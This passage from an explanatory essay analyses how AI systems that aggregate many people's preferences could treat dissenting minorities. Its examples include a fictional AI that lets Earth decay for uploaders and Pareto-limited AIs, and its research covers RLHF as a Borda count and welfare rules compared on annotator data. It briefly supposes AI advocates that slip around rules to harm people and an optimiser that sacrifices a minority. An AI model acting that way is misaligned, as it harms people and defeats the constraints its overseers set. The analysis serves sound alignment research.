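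The procedure would probably treat a peaceful refuser well. If she only wants a liveable planet and the uploaded people have plenty of resources, their delegates lose little by agreeing to keep Earth liveable in return for her vote. But a vengeful refuser would get more. Suppose 5% of people are refusers who want to torment everyone who has uploaded, an outcome each uploaded person scores at −1,000,000. Each uploaded person's expected score is then 95% of 10,000 plus 5% of −1,000,000, or −40,500, so they would rather accept a future worth nothing to them than take that chance. Refusers could also be the victims, if some uploaded people thought that anyone who chose death over uploading deserved punishment.

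DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes changes to AIs' bargaining strategies that make every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. These changes can reduce the damage from conflict without shifting bargaining power, so they would not be enough to remove the fanatics' advantage, which comes from the random vote. If the designers removed the random vote instead, a solid majority could again do whatever it liked to everyone else.

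### An AI that may only make Pareto improvements

One proposed fix is to let the delegates choose only Pareto improvements, which make at least one person better off and no one worse off. Punishing heretics would make the heretics worse off, so the fanatics couldn't threaten to do it. Unlike a total optimiser, an AI limited to Pareto improvements would never hurt some people to help others.

Cederborg objects that this AI would have no option it could choose, because in a group of billions somebody will think that any given option, including doing nothing, makes things worse. Whether he is right depends on which situation the AI compares each option with (the baseline) and on which of people's wishes count.

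Keep and Decay show how much the baseline matters. Under the assumptions in the earlier discussion of maximin, all 100 people would score 41 if CelestAI had never offered uploading, but those who stay under Keep score 40 because they miss their neighbours.

| Baseline | Everyone's score in it | Is Keep allowed? | Is Decay allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can upload | 41 | No | No |
| Nobody can upload, ignoring the wish for neighbours | 40 | Yes | No |
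| Earth has already decayed and nobody has uploaded | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Against the highest baseline, the 50 who stay on Earth under Keep each lose a point, so any one of them could stop the other 50 from uploading. The AI could prevent this by giving each person who stays something worth at least a point to them, such as better medicine. Against the lowest baseline, the AI could leave five people on a ruined planet, because they would be no worse off than before. A refuser is therefore much safer if the AI uses a baseline from before the decay.

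Some objections are harder to settle with compensation. Suppose a fanatic thinks it is wicked for a powerful AI to let heretics go unpunished, and the baseline is a world without the AI. If the AI punishes a heretic, the heretic is worse off than in the baseline. If it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off, because an AI the fanatic considers wicked now rules the world. So if no one may end up worse off than in the baseline, these two people are enough to rule out every option.

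A reader of Cederborg's post replied that the fanatic might be willing to trade. In the reader's example, nine heretics and one fanatic share 20 cakes, and the fanatic gains a point for each cake he eats and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 and the heretics get one each, he comes out two points ahead and everyone is better off. But one person who refuses every trade can still block everything.

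The reader also suggested a different baseline, in which the AI already exists but does nothing. The fanatic could then no longer object just because the AI exists. Another fanatic might still object as soon as it did anything, on the grounds that only an idle AI rules nobody. There would then be no Pareto improvements, but the AI could safely do nothing, because that is the baseline, so the design would be useless but still coherent.

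Ignoring people's wishes about other people's lives makes a bigger difference. The fanatic's wish to see heretics punished would no longer count. The AI would also have to ignore his wish for a righteous ruler, which isn't about anyone else's life in particular but would block the same options. If only people's own lives counted, curing a disease would be a Pareto improvement as long as nobody's own life got worse. This would protect people in a similar way to Carlsmith's boundaries. Cederborg is therefore right if everyone can veto an option over anything they care about, but his conclusion doesn't follow if they can veto it only over its effects on their own lives.

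But some wishes about other people are worth counting. An uploaded mother may want her son on Earth to have a doctor, and the AI would ignore that wish. It would still have to avoid making his life worse than the baseline, but it would have no duty to improve it.

### A say over what the AI wants for you

Cederborg thinks all these designs share a flaw, which is that a person has almost no influence over the goals the AI adopts about them. He calls any AI that does what a group wants a Group AI, and argues that a group is a different kind of thing from its members. If Gregg wants to upload his mind, an AI that does what he wants may kill every cell in his body without having misunderstood him. In the same way, an AI can do exactly what humanity wants and be terrible for some of the people in it.

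His remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over the goals the AI adopts about them. In a simple version from the 2023 post, the AI may take a preference about Steve into account only if that preference expresses concern for his well-being or if Steve approves. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish him, so they couldn't use it to bargain.

Cederborg argues that no Group AI can give each person a say over its goals for them. He imagines a man named Dave who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any view about rights or autonomy. A Group AI would alter Dave because that is clearly what the group wants, whereas an AI that gave Dave a say over its goals for him would leave him alone.

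A refuser is in much the same position as Dave, and the remedy would protect her from people who want her uploaded because refusers annoy them. The rule from 2023 is weaker against people who mean well. If her sister sincerely believes that uploading would be good for her, the sister's wish counts as concern for the refuser's well-being, so the AI may include it without the refuser's approval. Requiring approval for every preference would prevent this, but the AI would then have to ignore a stranger's wish to rescue an unconscious person, unless it could infer that person's approval in advance.

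The remedy also does little to prevent neglect. The uploaded people may want Earth's sunlight but have no wishes about the refusers. If the AI takes the sunlight to please them, it harms the refusers without adopting a goal about them. Cederborg himself calls this kind of influence necessary for safety but not sufficient.

A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post doubted that anyone would give the first very capable AIs the goal of combining everyone's wishes, and expected developers to build AIs that follow instructions instead. Cederborg answered that people could later use such an AI to build one that acts for all humanity. The Arbital page describes the same order, with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a possible goal for a second AI after a first one has done more limited tasks.

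### A separate utopia for each person

Another way to keep people from controlling each other is to separate them. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give every person a utopia of their own, built by an AI advocate that acts on that person's extrapolated volition. A few universal rules would forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoyed it, and stop people from using their utopias as weapons.

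In the discussion of the proposal, Cederborg objected that some of these advocates would want to hurt people and be clever enough to get round the rules. Suppose someone's advocate wants to punish Steve. Under the rules, any mind it creates must be glad to exist and nobody may torture it. The advocate could create OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and who suffers terribly from his inner conflicts. OldSteve consents to being created and nobody tortures him, but Steve regards OldSteve as himself and would be horrified.

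Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates, and that people who live far apart seldom hurt each other. Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would keep an advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and pointed out that a block could also stop Steve from finding out about OldSteve. Roko conceded that a harder problem would remain, since many people might want to create other people and rule over them, and the people they created might agree to an existence that was bad for them in some ways.

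Roko's other idea was to let anyone stop a computation they objected to by giving up the same amount of resources that another person had spent on it. Both amounts would be destroyed. Cederborg answered that ten people with few needs could use this to kill nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with an equal share, the ten would give up nine of their ten shares and live on the last one. A 55% majority could wipe out the other 45% in the same way and still have a tenth of the original resources left.

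A refuser may not want the kind of utopia on offer. Roko describes what happens inside the utopias as computations, so she might have to upload to enter hers. Even if her advocate could build her a real farm, it couldn't give her back the neighbours who had left for their own utopias. It could create people who looked and acted like them, but these copies would not satisfy a wish for the neighbours themselves.

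She might do better with her share of the resources. If 8 billion people split the Sun's output equally, the sunlight that reaches Earth equals about 3.6 shares. Four refusers could pool their shares to keep the whole planet lit, without having to show that they would gain more from the sunlight than anyone else. Under Roko's payment rule, though, four people who objected to a living Earth could give up their own shares to stop sunlight from reaching it.

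## Language models trained on pooled preferences

In November 2023, eleven years after the story appeared, Iceman called it a product of its time in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. Iceman recalled that people in 2012 expected an AI to reason with symbols, rewrite its own source code and maximise a utility function that its programmers had probably specified wrongly. Iceman found no step in the AI systems of 2023 that picks the outcome with the highest utility.

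Training a language model involves something similar to maximising total satisfaction. Developers adjust the model so that its answers earn higher scores, which come from many people's pooled choices. The scores apply to answers rather than to states of the world, but a single score still has to represent people who disagree, so pooling can leave some of them out, as maximising a total can.

### From many choices to one score

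In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use everyone's choices together to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable. Any disagreement between them counts as noise around a single right answer.

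The usual reward model assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends on the gap between the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Imagine 100 annotators whose satisfaction with two answers is as follows.

| | Each of 60 people | Each of 40 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 1 | 400 |
| Answer B | 5 | 9 | 660 |

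If everybody reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The best fit gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's, so training pushes the language model toward A. Each member of the majority then gains one point, and each member of the minority loses eight. Decay sacrificed the refusers but produced a larger total, whereas training on these pooled choices leaves the minority worse off and lowers the total.

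The more strongly developers optimise the model for the scores, the worse the minority does. Developers normally limit this optimisation by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are $1.5^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation relative to the penalty. The model gives A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify pooling errors that look minor in the scores.

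The result also depends on people choosing reliably. Suppose each person's choices follow the formula above, with their own satisfaction in place of the reward scores. Someone whose satisfaction with the two answers differs by one point then picks the better answer only 73% of the time, while someone with a gap of eight points almost always does. A now wins 44% of the comparisons, so training favours B. If the minority almost never picks A, each member of the majority must pick it more than five times in six for A to come out ahead. Inconsistent choices therefore help the minority, because they let strong preferences count for more than mild ones.

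### Training as a Borda count

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues restated an older mathematical result about the Borda count, a voting rule, for RLHF. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers in the order of their Borda scores. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equal to its actual win rate, which is its Borda score, and an answer with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted win rate.

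Borda scores reward broad acceptability, so they favour compromises over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics say they also favour bland answers. The scores also depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose the 100 annotators see a third answer, C, and 35 of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 25 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A has the highest Borda score. If somebody then adds a paraphrase of C that people find exactly as good as C, B overtakes A, even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C.

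| Answers compared | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 57.5% | A |
| A, B, C and the paraphrase | 60% | 63.3% | B |

Adding a paraphrase of C puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind. B beats C by a wider margin than A does, and the paraphrase makes that margin count twice. Language models easily produce many versions of one answer, so this could happen often. The survey describes a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If C and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, the paraphrase no longer affects the result. A wins again, and the minority is no better off than before the paraphrase was added.

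Many developers simplify the data further by recording only which answer the majority preferred. The reward model then ranks answers by how many one-on-one majority contests they win. Here, A wins all its contests, as it would under Cederborg's Condorcet AI, and the training data contains no record of what the 40 chose.

Another weakness of real reward models is that they calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved for a simple class of reward models that the best fit can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. Fitting prioritises the differences that matter most across all the comparisons, and may get a less influential one wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. Neither proof shows how often this happens, but it means that a language model trained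 on pooled choices may pass up a Pareto improvement, which a total optimiser never does.

### What one choice per person leaves out

An early response was MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies the maximin idea to groups of people with similar preferences, and trains the language model for the group it serves worst. In the example, a model that had to give the same answer every time would give B, because the lower group score is 5 with B and 1 with A. A model that could vary its answers would give A four times in nine, so that both groups averaged 5.44. Always giving B would produce a higher overall average, 6.6, so training for the worst-served group also has a drawback.

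A developer can do this only if they have some idea of which groups exist and how strongly they feel. Anonymous choices may not contain that information. If 100 people are indifferent between two answers and pick at random, each answer wins about half the comparisons. The same happens if 50 people love the first answer and hate the second, while the other 50 feel the opposite. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from a polarised one. The distinction matters for a rule that prioritises the worst-off, because either answer hurts nobody in the indifferent population but half of the polarised one.

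A second comparison from each person can help, because if people answered the same question again, the indifferent ones would repeat their choice half the time and the polarised ones would repeat it every time. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. Other researchers have tried asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose.

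Even the total is hard to recover from single comparisons. Gölz and colleagues (2025) measured the loss by dividing total satisfaction under the best possible policy by total satisfaction under the policy a method produces. In the example, always giving A produces a ratio of 660/400, or 1.65. The worst possible ratio grows with $\eta$, a measure of how reliably people pick the better answer. For large $\eta$, it is at least about $\eta/2$ for any method that uses one comparison per person, and at least about $\eta$ for standard RLHF with no penalty for drifting. Reliable people pick A whether it is slightly better or vastly better, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they care.

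A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the $\eta/2$ limit. It trains a model so that, on average, people prefer its answers to those of any rival model at least half the time. Despite its name, it doesn't multiply people's scores. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses among the three at random. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, it always gives that answer. In the example that answer is A, so a method with the best possible worst-case guarantee for the total still does nothing for these 40 people.

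Developers could instead ask people for their scores, but people could exaggerate them. If each of the 60 claimed to value A at 10 and B at 0, A's total would rise to 640 and B's would fall to 360.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant roughly 40 questions to learn how they would balance goals such as patients' survival after a transplant, fewer deaths on the waiting list and fairness. They combined the answers into one utility function and searched for the heart allocation policy that maximised it. Their policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

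This program is a total optimiser with the maximising step that Iceman couldn't find in 2023, though it can only decide who gets a heart. Its 95% score measures success by the combined function, so, as is usual for total optimisers, it doesn't show how well the policy suits a participant with unusual priorities. Zilberstein and colleagues leave other ways of combining people's priorities for future work.

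### Welfare rules compared on human choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculated how satisfied each person would be under several rules, compared with picking between two options at random. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices in existing data. The choices were between two kidney patients, two recipients of donated food, two language model responses or two outcomes of a trolley problem, in which a vehicle will kill one group or another. The researchers did not train a new language model for each rule.

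One rule maximises total satisfaction. Another copies standard RLHF, which provably gives each person the same average satisfaction as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that annotator's choice. A "random dictatorship" also draws people at random, but always follows what the chosen person really prefers. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a lie can only worsen the outcome for that person when they are drawn. The last rule, harm-bounded alignment, maximises total satisfaction provided nobody falls below a chosen floor. Maximin for individuals is the special case where the floor is set as high as possible, which protects the worst-off person as far as possible.

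The rules give quite different results for the 60 and the 40 in the earlier example.

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Majority's average | Minority's average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0% | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Standard RLHF or random dictatorship | 60% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.04 |
| RLHF with a strong push ($\beta=10$) | 98% | 5.98 | 1.14 | 4.04 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 5.5 | 5 | 5.3 |
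| Best for the worst-off group | 44% | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.44 |

Maximising the total leaves the majority half a point worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar result in the language model data from 2,387 annotators. Maximising the total, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked its responses at random. No annotator was worse off than that when the floor was set at the random-choice level.

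The floor on each person's satisfaction lowered the average, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. On a single question with two possible answers, one person who preferred A could force a coin toss even if 99 others preferred B. The floor usually lowers the average less over many questions, because a person can lose on some and gain on others.

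For random dictatorship, the researchers also calculated how much of the possible gain over random choice it gave up.

| Decision | Share of the possible gain lost | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food recipients | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

In theory, the loss can approach the whole of the possible gain if a large majority has a weak preference and a small minority has a very strong opposite one. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in their four datasets, which is some evidence that cases as lopsided as Decay are uncommon in everyday choices. Participants mostly agreed about which features of kidney patients and food recipients mattered, but disagreed about how much they mattered. They disagreed more fundamentally about trolley problems and language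 model responses.

The last column gives the accuracy of the estimated preferences on choices the researchers had set aside. Guessing would be right half the time, so the individual results for trolley problems deserve little trust. The food data come from only 19 people. The kidney estimates are much better, and a more flexible preference model changed those results by only about 1%.

### Whose preferences get into the data

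A rule can only protect people whose preferences are in the data. Collecting human choices is expensive, so some developers give an AI a description of a person and have it predict what that person would choose. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend a limited budget for collecting real choices.

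The method first estimates how accurately the AI's predictions represent each person. It then picks the comparison where a real answer would do most good, updates the estimates and repeats. It gives more weight to gains for badly represented people, using a formula from the same family as the Atkinson rule. In the main fairness setting, the formula's inequality aversion is 6, so a small improvement for someone whose accuracy score is 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. The researchers also gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people, to represent a group that an application might want to serve especially well.

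With real answers for 20% of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on the true answers alone. The gap measures how well the models predicted people's preferences. Ding and colleagues simulated collecting answers by hiding ones that existing datasets already contained, and they trained the models on synthetic preferences. Their results support the method for allocating a budget, but they haven't yet tested it by collecting answers from people.

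Better data also wouldn't guarantee a refuser better treatment, because a model could predict her wishes perfectly and still follow the majority. If she avoids the AI altogether and the data includes nobody like her, her preferences get no weight.

### A more powerful optimiser

These studies can't establish how a far more powerful AI would treat people whose wishes conflict with maximising total satisfaction. The annotators chose between existing options, such as two written answers. An AI like CelestAI could bring about outcomes that nobody had compared. A reward model would still score those outcomes, but people's choices between chat responses are weak evidence about whether it would score them sensibly.

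Wojtowicz and colleagues also treat people's preferences as fixed. Decay achieves its larger total by getting 45 people to change their minds, which none of the rules Wojtowicz and colleagues compare could do. They did find that satisfaction becomes more unequal under the total, RLHF and random dictatorship as people's choices become more consistent. But this finding concerns how firmly people's choices follow their preferences, and isn't direct evidence about an AI that can reshape a planet.

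Protections that work for a chatbot may fail when the AI makes one enormous decision. Suppose CelestAI had to leave everyone at least as well off, on average, as a coin toss between Keep and Decay would. By the original scores, it would maximise the expected total by choosing Decay with probability one half, giving each of the five firm refusers an expected 22.5 points. Over thousands of chat responses, a person who gets their way half the time ends up with roughly half of what they wanted. But Earth can decay only once, so the five would either keep a liveable planet or die on a degraded one.
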